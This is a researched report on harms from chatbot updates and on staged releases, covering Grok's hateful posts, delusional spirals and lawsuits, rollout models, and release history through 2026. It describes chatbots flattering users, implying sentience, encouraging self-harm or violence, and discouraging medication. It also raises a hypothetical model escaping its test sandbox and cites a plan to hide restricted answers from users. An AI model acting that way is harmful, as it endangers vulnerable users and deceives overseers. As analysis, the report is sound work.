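xAI (2025) traced the posts to a software update at about 11 p.m. Pacific time the night before. The update accidentally added a set of old instructions to the ones Grok normally received. xAI says it normally tests both the underlying model and the finished bot, including against the range of users found on X. It does not say whether it ran those tests on this update, and it later added new checks before release, which suggests a gap.

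Staff noticed the posts on the morning of 8 July and disabled Grok on X at about 3:13 that afternoon, 16 hours after the update. Their experiments pointed to three lines in Grok's instructions as the cause. One told Grok not to fear offending politically correct people, another to reflect the tone of the post it was answering, and a third to reply like a human and keep things engaging. In a thread that already contained hate speech, Grok continued in the same style. Bing had also copied its users' tone, but Grok had explicit instructions to do so. xAI deleted the old instructions and tested the fix on simulations of the threads that had triggered the posts.

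xAI says the fault was independent of the underlying model. Musk seemed less sure. In a post quoted by Maginative (2025), he said that he had spent hours trying to solve such problems through the system prompt, but that too much "garbage" was coming from the foundation model. Both explanations could be partly right, since instructions can only bring out something the model is able to produce, and a differently trained model might have ignored them or refused.

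The posts caused another fault a few days later. The new Grok 4 has no surname, so when users asked for one, it searched the web and found the "MechaHitler" meme. Willison (2025), a programmer who writes about language models, recorded xAI's explanation and how it changed the instructions again to fix the fault.

Neither the GPT-4o update nor the Grok update involved a larger model, so a company that reserved its most careful testing for big new models would have paid little attention to either.

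### Delusions in long conversations

Grok's posts were public, so anyone on X could see that something was wrong. A conversation that feeds a delusion is usually private and may go on for months before a relative or doctor sees it.

*Characterizing Delusional Spirals through Human-LLM Chat Logs* (Moore, Anthis and colleagues, 2026) examined the chat logs of 19 people who had reported psychological harm from a chatbot, or whose families had reported it. A language model labelled the 391,562 messages for 28 kinds of behaviour, and the researchers checked a sample. The chatbot attributed great significance to the user or their ideas in 37.5% of its messages, and implied that it was sentient in 21.2%. Common themes included impossible physics, such as faster-than-light travel, and the belief that the chatbot was conscious.

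The answers to people in crisis were inconsistent. After 69 messages expressing thoughts of suicide or self-harm, the chatbot discouraged self-harm or suggested outside help 56% of the time, and encouraged or assisted it about 10% of the time. After 82 messages expressing violent thoughts, it discouraged violence in 17% of cases and encouraged it in a third. (One passage gives 17% for encouragement too, probably by mistake.)

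The researchers read every message that the model had labelled as suicidal or violent. They confirmed 85% of the suicidal labels but only 62% of the violent ones. The sample was chosen because things had gone badly, so real cases were much more common in it than in ordinary traffic. False alarms should therefore make up a larger share of what a similar system flags among all of ChatGPT's users.

After the user or the chatbot expressed romantic interest, the conversation continued on average more than twice as long as after other messages. The researchers say that such talk might cause excessive use or result from it, and the data can't show which. The sample also can't show how common these spirals are, because many participants came from a support group, some had already appeared in the press, and the researchers left out logs without evidence of delusions.

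About 81% of the chats were with GPT-4o and 12% with GPT-5. GPT-4o may have had the larger share because it was the model these people had available, so the shares don't show that it is more dangerous. The researchers had too little data to compare the two, but GPT-5 also showed sycophancy and delusional content.

*DelusionEval* (2026) had current models continue 589 distinct conversation histories from 18 people who had reported delusional spirals, then compared the new replies with the originals. The current models still behaved in ways typical of such spirals. As in OpenAI's replays, an older model had written the earlier replies, so the test can't show whether a current model would have led the user to the same point.

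Dohnány, Kurth-Nelson and colleagues (2025), in *Technological folie à deux*, propose that a feedback loop can strengthen a user's suspicions. The user states a suspicion, and the chatbot, trained on ratings from people who like agreement, treats it as reasonable. The user becomes more certain and says so. Those messages stay in the conversation and influence the next answer, which agrees more strongly. The title refers to a rare psychiatric condition in which two people share and reinforce a delusion.

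They tested the idea by having one copy of GPT-4o-mini play a paranoid user and another play the chatbot, in 300 conversations of ten turns. Each copy's paranoia increased the other's. But the researchers had told the chatbot which of six personas to adopt, some of them paranoid, and no human took part, so the experiment shows that the loop is possible but doesn't show that it makes people ill. Two of the researchers have seen similar patterns in their own clinics, and they say that causes are hard to infer from such reports. Olisaeloka, Nunez and colleagues (2026), in *Artificial intelligence (AI) psychosis*, likewise call their explanation provisional. They suggest that a user's existing vulnerabilities combine with the chatbot's sycophancy and false statements.

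Individual medical cases show why the cause is difficult to establish. *Substance-induced manic psychosis in which delusions were corroborated by a chatbot* (Shah and Morrin, 2026) describes a man in his 30s with no psychiatric history who became manic after taking psilocybin, ketamine, cocaine and alcohol. GPT-4o told him that he was not crazy and might be "a prototype for what's next". After he reached hospital, it discouraged him from taking the antipsychotic that doctors had prescribed, and he refused the drug. It also gave some sensible advice, such as to sleep and not to leave his job without a plan. Shah and Morrin think the drugs he had taken were the likelier cause of the episode and call any contribution from the chatbot speculative. The evidence that it interfered with treatment is stronger, because he cited a chatbot's advice when he refused the antipsychotic.

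*Chatbots, delusions, and treatment failure* (Palaniyappan and Krishnadas, 2026) describes a 19-year-old who already had psychosis when he began spending most evenings with a chatbot. The chatbot may have affected the course of his illness, but it can't have started it. *Digital Echo Chambers* (Aquilina, 2026) reports on a 13-year-old girl who began messaging a chatbot three months before she reached hospital. The chatbot had suggested that she had supernatural powers. The timing makes a causal role more plausible, but she also had a fever and confusion, so doctors had to look for a physical illness.

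A Danish team searched the records of nearly 54,000 psychiatric patients, according to Aarhus University's *New research*. Futurism, a technology news site, reports that 181 notes mentioned chatbots, and Moore and colleagues put the number of patients with possible harm at 38. That is 0.07% of the patients, which matches OpenAI's figure for psychosis and mania only by coincidence. OpenAI's figure is the share of users who show symptoms in a given week, while the Danish figure depends on whether a psychiatrist happened to ask about chatbots and write down the answer. The true number of affected patients could be much higher, or it could be lower if some of the 38 would have become worse anyway.

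### What the lawsuits allege and what courts have decided

Adam Raine, 16, died by suicide on 11 April 2025, and his parents sued OpenAI that August. They allege that ChatGPT gave him detailed instructions and that OpenAI put profit before children's safety. Thubron reports in *OpenAI blames teen's suicide on his "misuse" of ChatGPT* that the company denies ChatGPT caused the death and says he broke its terms of use. OpenAI also says that the complaint quotes his chats selectively and that he had told the chatbot his suicidal thoughts began at age 11. The logs OpenAI cited are under seal, so outsiders can't check them. Raine died two weeks before the sycophantic update, so that version can't have been responsible.

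Seven more suits against OpenAI followed in November 2025. Orlins reports in *ChatGPT Mentioned Suicide to a Teenager 1,275 Times* that four of them concern suicides and three concern delusions that led to psychiatric hospital care.

Another pair of cases concerns Stein-Erik Soelberg, who killed his mother and then himself in August 2025. Both estates allege that ChatGPT fed his belief that people around him, including her, were plotting against him. OpenAI asked a federal judge to dismiss the suit by Soelberg's estate because his mother's estate was already suing in a California court. Legal Newsline's *OpenAI can’t pull plug on family’s suit claiming ChatGPT provoked murder-suicide* (2026) reports that the judge refused on 13 April 2026. He ruled that the cases differed enough to proceed side by side, but did not decide whether either claim was true. The California court has since combined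 the mother's case with a dozen others.

People have continued to file lawsuits. *Lawsuit says ChatGPT encouraged disabled man’s suicide attempt* (Carroll, 2026) reports on a man with bipolar disorder who says that ChatGPT encouraged his manic thinking. On 16 October 2026, Tech Justice Law (2026), which represents people suing technology companies, announced three more lawsuits, including one over the death of 15-year-old Mathias Habib in Lebanon that April.

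LBCI's *Lebanese family sues OpenAI over death of 15-year-old Mathias Habib* (2026) reports the family's claims that he had no history of mental illness and had asked ChatGPT about Stoic philosophy, and that over three months it steered him towards nihilism. The family also says that 23 days before he died, he asked it about ending his life, and that OpenAI alerted nobody. If this account, so far only the family's, is accurate, this happened months after OpenAI's October 2025 improvements, in the kind of slow conversation that tests of single answers miss.

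As of late 2026, no court appears to have decided whether ChatGPT caused any of these deaths or illnesses. A verdict would settle liability in one case but not show how often such cases occur, though chat logs and internal records that researchers could not otherwise see might become public at trial.

### From single cases to rates

One well-documented case proves that a failure can happen, but no number of cases shows how often it happens unless we also know how many people used the chatbot in the same way without coming to harm. *Understanding Risk and Dependency in AI Chatbot Use from User Discourse* (Zhu, Coifman and Jin, 2026) analysed 2,428 posts from two Reddit forums about the dangers of AI and chatbot addiction. The posts are useful for learning what kinds of trouble people describe, but people who were content with their chatbot had little reason to post there.

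Chatbot companies hold the missing data on how many users have been harmed. Moore and colleagues want them to share anonymised reports of harm, including borderline cases, with outside researchers and health authorities. This would improve the count of harms but would not show which ones the chatbot caused.

An A/B test could measure harm better if it counted warning signs instead of thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings. Suppose OpenAI gave an update to randomly chosen users and compared their rate of apparent psychosis or mania with that of users on the old version. To have an 80% chance of detecting a 20% rise, from 0.07% to 0.084%, the test would need about 620,000 people in each group for a week. If only 0.02% of users had real symptoms and the other flags were false alarms, detecting a 20% rise in real cases would take about 7 million people per group. Each group would still be under 1%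 of ChatGPT's users in October 2025.

Even then, a more agreeable chatbot might only make people more willing to write about beliefs they already held, so clinicians would have to follow up with some users. A week may also be too short, because the girl in Aquilina's report had been writing to her chatbot for three months before she reached hospital.

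## Models of when gradual release reduces harm

An A/B test that counts warning signs can reveal that an update hurts people, but only after it has hurt some of them. A simple formula shows how large that cost is and how much a small first stage can save:

harm before repair = failure rate × conversations per day × days until repair × harm per failure

A staged rollout reduces the number of conversations that reach the new version. It does not change the failure rate or the harm per failure, and it can delay repairs.

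### What a small stage catches

Suppose a chatbot handles a billion conversations a day, and a new version gives a dangerous answer in one of every 100,000. A full release would cause 10,000 failures a day. If the developer takes five days to find and repair the fault, the total is 50,000 failures, compared with 500 if the new version handles only 1% of conversations during that time.

The result is very different for a failure that occurs once in 100 million conversations. A 1% stage has 50 million conversations in five days, so the expected number of failures is 0.5. The chance that none occurs is e⁻⁰·⁵, or about 61%. In that case the developer would probably widen access, and at full release the failure would occur about ten times a day.

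| Failure rate | Failures in five days, full release | Failures in five days, 1% stage | Chance that the stage has none |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 in 100,000 | 50,000 | 500 | Almost zero |
| 1 in 10 million | 500 | 5 | 0.7% |
| 1 in 100 million | 50 | 0.5 | 61% |
| 1 in 1 billion | 5 | 0.05 | 95% |

Even if no failures occur during the stage, the true rate could be as high as one in 17 million, using the same upper bound as for a clean test. At that rate, there would be 60 failures a day at full traffic.

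A longer or larger stage would catch more failures. A stage needs about 300 million conversations to have a 95% chance of including at least one of the one-in-100-million failures. That takes 30 days at 1% of traffic or three days at 10%, and the expected number of failures is three either way.

These figures overstate the benefit of staging because they assume that the repair takes five days whatever the size of the stage. Developers often notice a fault only after a certain number of failures, and a small stage produces failures more slowly. If one failure in 100 is reported and the developer acts after ten reports, about 1,000 failures will occur before the developer acts. At one failure per 100,000 conversations, that many failures take 2.4 hours to accumulate at full release and ten days at 1%.

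If the repair then takes another five days, the total is 51,000 failures at full release and 1,500 at 1%. The whole reduction comes from the repair period. A developer that could restore the old version within an hour would have about 1,400 failures at full release and 1,000 at 1%, so staging would add little. Better monitoring would help more, because a developer that learned of half of all failures would have ten reports after about 20 failures.

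The stage also has to last long enough. In this example, a five-day stage would produce about five reports, so the developer would widen access before the tenth arrived.

Staging therefore prevents the most harm when a failure is common and easy to notice but slow to repair. It helps least with very rare failures, which include some of the worst. If a single one-in-100-million failure were catastrophic, it would have a 39% chance of happening during the five-day stage. Otherwise it would probably happen within a day of the full release, and the stage would only have postponed it.

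### Choosing the size of each stage

Companies often widen access on a fixed schedule. Apple's App Store, for instance, lets developers spread an update over seven days. Li, Mao and Bojinov (2023), in *Balancing Risk and Reward*, propose basing the size of each stage on the results so far. The developer first sets a budget, the most harm it will accept over the whole rollout, and a small probability of exceeding it.

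One method for staged rollouts measures harm as the difference between how users fare with the new version and how the same users would have fared with the old one. Nobody can observe how they would have fared, so the method estimates it from users who still have the old version. It also divides the permitted risk between stages. If the permitted chance of exceeding the harm budget is 5% over five equal stages, each stage is allowed about 1%, because 0.99⁵ is roughly 0.95.

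Before each stage, the method calculates the largest group that keeps the risk within that limit. Suppose the budget is 1,000 units of harm, and the developer expects the update to have no average effect, with a standard error of 0.01 units per user. Ignoring ordinary differences between users, the first stage could include about 43,000 people, since 43,000 × 0.01 × 2.33 is about 1,000, where 2.33 is the number of standard errors that leaves a 1% risk. If the results still suggest no effect and reduce the standard error to 0.002, the developer can raise the total to about 215,000. If they suggest that the budget has been used up, the rollout stops.

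This approach is sensible for common, moderate harms such as less accurate answers, but it suits rare disasters badly because they barely change an average until they happen. Li and colleagues also assume that the version one user gets doesn't affect anyone else. That assumption fails for misuse, where the victim of a fraud or an attack may never have used the chatbot.

### Waiting while knowledge accumulates

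Economists have studied a broader version of the problem, in which a society decides how quickly to adopt a technology that may turn out to be dangerous. They reach conflicting conclusions, mainly because they make different assumptions about how people discover the danger.

Acemoglu and Lensman (2024), in *Regulating Transformative Technologies*, assume that knowledge comes with time, whether or not anyone uses the technology. Their economy has many sectors, each of which can keep an old technology or switch to a new one that improves faster. The new technology may have a hidden danger. If it does, a disaster will strike at some random time, and some of the sectors that have switched will be unable to switch back. A sector should switch once

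extra output now > μ × λ × η × loss if it cannot switch back

Here μ is the current probability that the technology is dangerous, λ is the yearly rate at which a disaster would occur if it is, and η is the probability that the sector would be unable to stop using it. Each year without a disaster lowers μ, so waiting makes the switch safer, and the sectors where a disaster would do the least harm adopt the technology first.

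In their worked example, the technology has a 20% chance of being dangerous. If it is, the disaster takes 20 years to arrive on average, and half of the sectors that have adopted the technology can't switch back to the old one. Damage in a sector is between one and five times its output. After 20 years without a disaster, the chance that the technology is dangerous falls to 8%, and after 40 years to 3%. Full adoption takes about 40 years if the new technology improves by 2.6% a year, and almost 60 if it improves by 3.8%.

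In dangerous sectors, faster improvement in a technology can justify slower adoption, because damage grows with the technology's abilities, while a short delay gives up little compared with decades of rapid growth afterwards. With the same numbers, the formula has the safest sector switching after about nine years when improvement is faster and 18 when it is slower. The most harmful sector switches after about 59 and 43 years, respectively. Acemoglu and Lensman find that faster improvement always favours faster adoption when damage is small compared with the benefits.

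The 40- and 60-year figures are illustrations, not forecasts. The 20% comes from doubling the median answer in a survey about existential risk, to allow for lesser disasters. The example also assumes that the two technologies start out equally good, so nobody gains by switching at first. If the new technology started out 30% better, the safest sector would switch at once.

The argument about irreversibility carries over to chatbots. A developer should move more slowly where it can't undo a mistake, such as in schools that have rebuilt their teaching around a chatbot. Without regulation, companies will usually move too fast because they bear only part of the damage. A uniform tax on use would slow adoption in every sector but couldn't change the order in which sectors adopt, and the most profitable uses may be among the most harmful. Acemoglu and Lensman therefore suggest that regulators could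 let low-risk sectors adopt freely and make high-risk ones wait until the technology has a longer record.

### Learning that needs users

In *How Learning About Harms Impacts the Optimal Rate of Artificial Intelligence Adoption*, Gans (2024) assumes instead that harm becomes visible only through use, so society learns nothing by waiting. His model has two periods. If the technology is harmful, the chance of finding out in the first period equals the share of society that adopts it, so adoption by everyone would be certain to reveal the harm.

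Suppose a technology brings a benefit of 1 in each period, and causes damage of 4 if it is harmful. Without any chance to learn, society should adopt it only if the probability of harm is below 25%. At 30%, the expected result in the first period is 1 − 0.3 × 4, a loss of 0.2. But full adoption also reveals whether the technology is safe. There is a 70% chance that it is, in which case society gains 1 in the second period. Otherwise, society stops using it. If the second period counts for 90% as much as the first, the expected total is −0.2 + 0.9 × 0.7, a gain of 0.43. Society should therefore adopt the technology at once, despite the expected loss in the first period. With these numbers, the same is true for any probability of harm up to about 39%.

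If society can't reverse its choice, the result depends on what it believed beforehand. With a 20% probability of harm, it would have adopted fully without any learning, and should now start with 69%. With 28%, it would not have adopted at all, and should now start with 42%. (These figures and the 39% come from working through his equations for expected welfare, because the solutions printed in the manuscript seem to contain algebraic slips.)

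His table shows how the chance to learn changes adoption in the first period, compared with a society that can't learn. Optimists are those who would have adopted anyway.

| How people learn | Adoption can be reversed | Adoption can't be reversed |
|---|---|---|
| Through use | Faster | Slower for optimists, sometimes faster for pessimists |
| In the laboratory, over time | No change | Slower for optimists, no change for pessimists |

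Gans accepts that laboratory tests work well for products such as medicines, but doubts that they can show how people will change their behaviour in response to a technology. A chatbot might make schoolwork harder to assess and discourage students, or it might be a good personal tutor, and a short test could miss both effects.

This is an argument against waiting for laboratory results, but only partly against small stages. Project Syndicate's *The Right Way to Regulate AI* draws the milder conclusion that society should run more small-scale experiments instead of pausing development. Such experiments have little value in Gans's model, because it assumes that a 1% release is only 1% as informative as a full one. That is much too pessimistic for common chatbot failures. At a failure rate of one in 100,000, five days at 1% of traffic produce 500 cases, which is about as much warning as anyone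 needs.

His assumption fits extremely rare failures better. At a failure rate of one in 10 billion, five days of full traffic have a 39% chance of producing a case, while a 1% stage has a 0.5% chance. If a single case can do great harm, these are also the most dangerous failures to learn about through full release.

### Testing, approval and liability

A developer may skip a small stage that it knows would be useful, because other people bear most of the harm. In *Regulating Artificial Intelligence*, Guerreiro, Rebelo and Teles (2023) study which rules would correct this. Their January 2024 revision finds that neither mandatory testing nor mandatory approval is enough. In their analysis, the developer also decides how novel to make the AI system, and more novelty brings more uncertainty about its harms. A regulator that only tests and approves the finished product leaves that decision to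 the developer, who cares too little about the public and so builds something too risky.

Making the developer pay for all the harm would solve the problem, but a company can pay only so much. Suppose releasing a model to everyone earns the developer 10 and has a 5% chance of causing harm worth 400. The expected harm is 20, so the developer should test first. Under full liability it would, because immediate release would lose it 10 on average. If the law caps payments at the developer's revenue, the expected payment falls to 0.5, and immediate release earns the developer 9.5 on average.

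Requiring a small test largely fixes this problem. Once the test shows that the model is harmful, even capped liability would take all of the developer's revenue of 10, so the developer gains nothing from a full release. Testing combined with capped liability therefore leads to the right choices whenever a test is worth having, though it somewhat delays models that were safe enough to release immediately.

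Guerreiro, Rebelo and Teles (2026) reach almost the opposite conclusion in a rewritten version of the paper. A limited test followed by approval or withdrawal now achieves the best outcome by itself, and liability fails. They changed two assumptions. First, the developer has already designed the model, so nobody has to influence how novel it is. Second, the developer is sincerely more optimistic than society about the risks, and the regulator doesn't know by how much.

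In the same example, an optimistic developer that puts the chance of harm at 1% instead of 5% expects to pay 4 under full liability, so it still expects a profit of 6 from immediate release. A tax based on expected harm could correct this only if the regulator knew what the developer believed, and developers would pretend to be pessimistic to lower the tax. A limit on the number of users works whatever the developer believes.

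Each version is convincing about the problem it isolates, but a real developer may well underestimate the dangers and also choose how much risk to build in, which would probably call for both approval and liability. The 2026 result also depends on trusting the regulator, since it defines the best outcome by the regulator's beliefs. If the regulator is too fearful or too relaxed, its decisions will also be wrong.

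The best size for a test depends on how quickly a small group yields information. Guerreiro and colleagues assume that the first few users reveal the most. For example, their formula allows the chance of learning about the harm to equal the square root of the share of people who take part, so testing with 1% of the population gives a 10% chance and 25% gives 50%. The best test includes more people when the information is valuable and fewer when each extra user is likely to suffer or cause harm.

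The papers therefore give a 1% release very different values:

| Model | What a 1% release reveals | Favoured policy |
|---|---|---|
| Acemoglu and Lensman | Nothing beyond what time reveals anyway | Wait, then adopt sector by sector |
| Gans | 1% of what a full release would | Adopt widely if it can be undone and harm isn't too likely |
| Guerreiro and colleagues, January 2024 | Everything | Compulsory small test plus liability |
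| Guerreiro and colleagues, 2026 | More than 1% of what a full release would | Limited test, then approval or withdrawal |

Any of these models can be right for chatbots, depending on the harm. A release to a few thousand users would reveal that a chatbot flatters everyone, as long as someone measured flattery. If the chatbot helped users carry out a rare kind of attack, that might not be discovered until months after general release.

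Guerreiro and colleagues also consider users who don't notice that a product is bad for them, a case that resembles the GPT-4o update. Normally, users will pay less for a product that harms them, which gives the developer some reason to hold back. If they don't notice the harm, they pay full price and the developer loses that reason.

### Early users and late harms

An early stage of a rollout can mislead developers if its users differ from those who join later. Suppose a model gives a dangerous answer in one of every 1,000 conversations with people in crisis, and such conversations make up 0.1% of the total among volunteers but 1% after full release. The failure rate among volunteers would be one in a million conversations, and a developer who relied on it would underestimate the rate after full release by a factor of ten.

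Li and colleagues' method relies on choosing early users at random, which solves this for people who already use the chatbot but not for attackers, who are few and adapt to what they find. If 50 users were determined to misuse the model, a random 1% of users would include none of them about 60% of the time. For dangerous abilities, it is better to choose early users deliberately and watch them closely.

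*Staged release*, a post on an online AI risk forum, tentatively recommends something similar. Developers would first release a leading model without the option to train it further and without powerful scaffolding (software that lets a model work through long tasks). Alternatively, they would give fuller access only to trusted users, or to few enough others that they could monitor each one. This limits misuse during the first stage, but developers would learn little from trusted users about what untrusted ones will try.

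Staged rollouts are less effective against harms that appear slowly. If emotional dependence takes 90 days to become visible and the developer widens access after five days, the early stage avoids less than 6% of the exposure. Limiting every update to 1% of users for three months would avoid nearly all of it, but the next version would often be ready before the trial ended.

A developer can instead release the new version and keep a small, randomly chosen group on the old one for several months. This protects few people directly, but comparing the two groups would reveal a slow increase in harm that might otherwise be mistaken for a general trend. Some uncertainty would remain, and Guerreiro and colleagues account for it by letting the short-term harm in a test differ from the long-term harm. In their model, a developer can be right to withdraw a product that did little harm in its test if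 its long-term harm is still too uncertain.

Other harms appear only when nearly everyone has the technology. Giving a new chatbot to a random 1% of pupils won't show what happens to homework when the whole class has it. Releasing it to entire schools would give a better indication, but it wouldn't show the effects on a national election or job market.

### What waiting costs

Staged rollouts also delay the benefits of a better model. If a chatbot handles one billion conversations a day, a five-day stage at 1% leaves 4.95 billion conversations with the old version. If the new version would have prevented one dangerous medical answer in every 100,000 conversations, the delay allows 49,500 of them. Staging avoids the same number of failures when a new version adds them at that rate.

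Whether a delay is worthwhile therefore depends on how likely and how large each outcome is. Suppose an update has a 10% chance of adding one failure per 100,000 conversations and a 90% chance of removing one per million. On average, the five-day stage avoids 4,950 failures and allows 4,455 that the update would have prevented. The case for the stage is weak if the two kinds of failure are equally serious, and much stronger if the added failures could kill people and the removed ones were nuisances.

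The benefits lost to delay also add up over many releases. Li and colleagues, whose method expands a release as quickly as the harm budget allows, point out that some companies release thousands of features a year. A good stage can be short, though. If people will use a model for months, a five-day stage loses only a small part of the total benefit, even when the improvement is substantial.

*Staged release* gives another reason to be sceptical of staging. Most new models are only slightly more capable than the last, so there is little need to introduce them gradually. Staging may be unnecessary if a developer already tests well, protects the model against misuse and monitors its users. The post concedes that no company seems to do all of this well, and that staging will matter more once small advances could make catastrophic misuse possible.

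Its argument concerns misuse, where the size of a capability increase is a reasonable guide to the risk. The argument is less persuasive for harm to users, as the updates to GPT-4o and Grok showed.

### Rivals and open weights

A cautious developer may lose users to a less cautious one. In the example with a failure rate of one in 100,000, staging avoids 49,500 failures over five days. If 10% of conversations moved to a rival whose model failed once in 10,000, that model would produce 50,000 failures, slightly more than staging avoided. Such a large shift within five days is unlikely, because most users don't know which version they have. The risk of losing users would be more serious for a developer that held back a much better model for six months.

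Rules that apply to every developer remove most of this disadvantage, which is another reason for the compulsory test that Guerreiro and colleagues propose. National rules can be enough when the harm stays within one country. But a chatbot that helps with a biological attack could hurt people anywhere, and in that case countries generally need to cooperate, as they wrote in the earlier version of their paper. Until countries do, a careful developer does best to keep its stages short and informative, because each extra week gives rivals more opportunity to gain an advantage.

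When a model's weights are open, a flaw can go unrepaired indefinitely. If downloaded copies together handle a million conversations a day and fail in one of every 100,000, they cause ten failures a day for as long as people use them. In the 2026 model of Guerreiro and colleagues, the regulator should allow an irreversible release if its expected benefits exceed its expected harms and forbid it otherwise, because later information arrives too late to affect the decision.

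The developer can still learn about the model before publishing its weights. It can run the model on its own servers for some months and then decide whether to publish, or it can publish weaker versions first, as OpenAI did with GPT-2. A commenter on *Staged release* argues that staging implies not publishing the weights immediately. Hosting the model only shows how it behaves with its safeguards in place, so the developer also has to test what it does after someone has removed them.

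### Danger before any outside release

A gradual public release can't prevent harm that occurs while the developer is still training or testing a model. For example, a model in a cybersecurity test could escape its isolated environment and break into another company's systems.

The formula at the start of this section would put the harm at zero in such a case, because no outside user has had a conversation. For a model that can act on computer systems, exposure should be measured by what the model can reach and how long it can work before someone checks on it, rather than by the number of users.

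The best reply is to begin the stages earlier. A developer can treat training runs, internal tests and staff use as separate stages, and decide before each one which tools and networks the model may use. The developer would start with isolated systems and add access only after checking what the model did with the access it had. An internal stage stays small only if the isolation works, so the developer has to test the barriers as well as the model.

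## Staged releases from GPT-2 to 2026

Developers have released language models in stages since 2019, but they have changed how they divide the stages. OpenAI released GPT-2 one size at a time. From GPT-3 onwards it kept its models on its own servers and gradually let more people use them. In 2026 companies also released models with some abilities blocked, and the US government began to intervene in who got access.

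### GPT-2, one size at a time

OpenAI announced GPT-2 in February 2019 but released only the smallest of its four versions, with 124 million parameters, because it worried that people would use the larger ones to mass-produce fake news, spam and abuse. It released the 355-million-parameter version in May, the 774-million version in August, and the full model, with about 1.5 billion parameters, in November. OpenAI could not take back a version after releasing it, so all it could do was study each one before releasing the next.

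In August OpenAI announced that four outside research organisations were studying both the 774-million-parameter version and the unreleased full model. Cornell University was testing how easily machine-written disinformation fools people, the Middlebury Institute was looking at how terrorists and extremists might use GPT-2, and the University of Oregon was measuring GPT-2's biases. The University of Texas at Austin was checking whether software could still recognise GPT-2's writing after the model was trained further on specialised text.

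The Cornell researchers found that 72% of one group of readers judged GPT-2's articles credible, compared with 83% for real articles from the New York Times. A person had picked which of the model's articles to show, so the result is less a measure of the model's raw output than of what a propagandist could publish by screening it, which is probably the more realistic threat.

OpenAI thought that a useful detector of machine-written text would need to be right 99.9% to 99.99% of the time, but the best methods reached only the low to mid 90s. The gap matters because most text is written by people. If 100 out of 100,000 articles were machine-written, a detector that is right 95% of the time would catch 95 and wrongly flag about 5,000 human articles. At 99.9%, it would catch nearly all of the machine-written articles and wrongly flag about 100 human ones.

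OpenAI said in August that findings from its partners, or malicious use of the 774-million-parameter version, could still change its plan to release the full model. Neither did, and OpenAI released the full model in November, saying it had seen no strong evidence of misuse.

Many researchers thought that OpenAI had exaggerated the danger, and the accusation has lasted. Tech Trenches' *Same Song, New Ticker*, a December 2026 post on a programmer's blog, treats GPT-2 as the first in a series of alarming announcements that tend to coincide with product launches and fundraising. The critics were also right that other organisations could build such a model. By August 2019, more than five groups had told OpenAI they had replicated GPT-2, and Nvidia had trained a version with 8.3 billion parameters, over five times the size of the one OpenAI was holding back.

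OpenAI's reply was mostly about later models. It argued that the problems would grow as models did, and that developers needed to learn to coordinate. There were some signs of coordination. Nobody had publicly released a full-size GPT-2 by August, and Hugging Face and a team from the Allen Institute for AI and the University of Washington had adopted similar staged releases. This is a reasonable defence of the staged release, but it hardly depends on whether GPT-2 itself was dangerous, so no evidence about GPT-2 could count against it.

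### Staging by access

A weakness of releasing the smallest version first is that larger versions may have abilities it lacks. For example, only the full-size version of GPT-3, a later model, was good at three-digit sums, so anyone who had judged its safety from a smaller version could have missed an ability of this kind.

OpenAI never published GPT-3's weights. In June 2020 it opened the model to a small number of customers through an API, which let their software send prompts to the model on OpenAI's servers. Others joined a waiting list, which OpenAI dropped in November 2021. Early customers used the full model, so OpenAI could watch what it did in practice and cut off anyone who misused it. But outside researchers could not examine the model directly.

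GPT-4 reached users in similar stages, going first to testers, then to people on the new Bing's waitlist, and in March 2023 to paying ChatGPT users. The Bing preview exposed problems with long conversations that a smaller version of GPT-4 might not have shown.

### Mythos Preview and the head start for defenders

In April 2026 Anthropic announced Claude Mythos Preview and said it was too good at finding software security flaws for general release. Anthropic gave selected organisations access through a programme called Project Glasswing. By June it had extended access to about 150 more organisations, according to *AISN #75*, a newsletter from the Center for AI Safety, a research and advocacy group.

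Restricting a model like this can reduce the harm each later misuse does, whereas a small stage in the earlier formula reduces only the number of conversations that reach the new model. If the first users are the organisations that maintain important software, they can find and repair flaws before attackers get a similar model. The benefit depends on how many flaws they find and on whether everyone else installs the repairs.

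*I take responsibility* (Constantin, 2026) reports a claim by Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, that the company held Mythos back for four months. Amodei previously led the OpenAI research team that built GPT-2. Tech Trenches dates the delay from February to June and quotes him as saying that it probably lost Anthropic much of a lead of several months. The public learned about the model only in April, so for roughly the first half of the delay nobody outside Anthropic could have known that it was holding a model back.

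An unauthorised group also got into Mythos on the day Anthropic announced it, according to Tech Trenches. Freedom Bunker's *Skynet With A Press Office* (2026), a hostile and not very reliable account of Anthropic's year, says the group was on the chat service Discord. Neither source reports that the group did any damage, but a developer can't assume that only the people it approved are using a restricted model.

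ARI, an American policy group, called Anthropic's restraint commendable but said it was not a system of governance, because the next developer with such a model may choose differently.

### The voluntary review order of June 2026

The US government made its own proposal on 2 June, when President Trump signed an executive order on advanced AI that was less ambitious than an earlier draft. Mitchell (2026), in *Trump Signs Scaled-Back Executive Order on Preventing AI Cyber Threats*, reports that Trump had been due to sign a broader version on 21 May but postponed it because he disliked "certain aspects". He had reportedly heard objections from his former AI adviser David Sacks and others in the industry.

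The White House order *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security* gave several agencies 60 days to create a classified test of how well AI models can attack computer systems. The director of the National Security Agency would use the test to decide whether a model was powerful enough to count as a "covered frontier model".

The other was a voluntary arrangement for those models. A developer could ask whether its model was covered, give the government access to it for up to 30 days, and work with the government to choose which trusted partners would get it next. The order says that it does not authorise any compulsory licence or approval for new models.

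The executive order places the 30-day review before the developer shares the model with its other trusted partners, although the Center for AI Safety describes it as a period before general release. The law firm Fenwick's *What the New AI Executive Order Means for Businesses That Use AI* points out that the public usually gets a model only after the partners do, so the public's wait can be longer than 30 days. With two months of partner access, for example, it would be about three months. Reviewing the model this early makes sense because a developer that hasn't yet shared it with anyone else can still change almost anything.

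However, the review's classified test covers attacks on computers and leaves out biological weapons, persuasion and harm to users. So an update like the one that made GPT-4o sycophantic would not have come up for review.

Outsiders would also learn little from the test, because the order makes it classified and lets officials share the results with developers and researchers "as appropriate". The Center for AI Safety says that the order gave no central role to the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), the government's civilian body for testing AI, and that officials reportedly told CAISI days later to stop publishing its evaluations.

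### Fable 5: released, withdrawn and restored

Anthropic released Claude Fable 5 to the public on 9 June. It said the model was about as capable as Mythos Preview but had strong safeguards around biology and cybersecurity. Fable passed some requests on sensitive topics to Claude Opus 4.8, an older and weaker model (Tech Jack Solutions, 2026). Mythos 5, a version without the strictest safeguards, went to a few trusted organisations.

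The Center for AI Safety reports that Fable did the same with some requests for help in developing leading AI models, and that Anthropic at first planned to hide this from users. After complaints, Anthropic agreed to tell them. One drawback of restricting functions instead of people is that a user who gets a poor answer may not know whether the model is weak or has been deliberately restricted.

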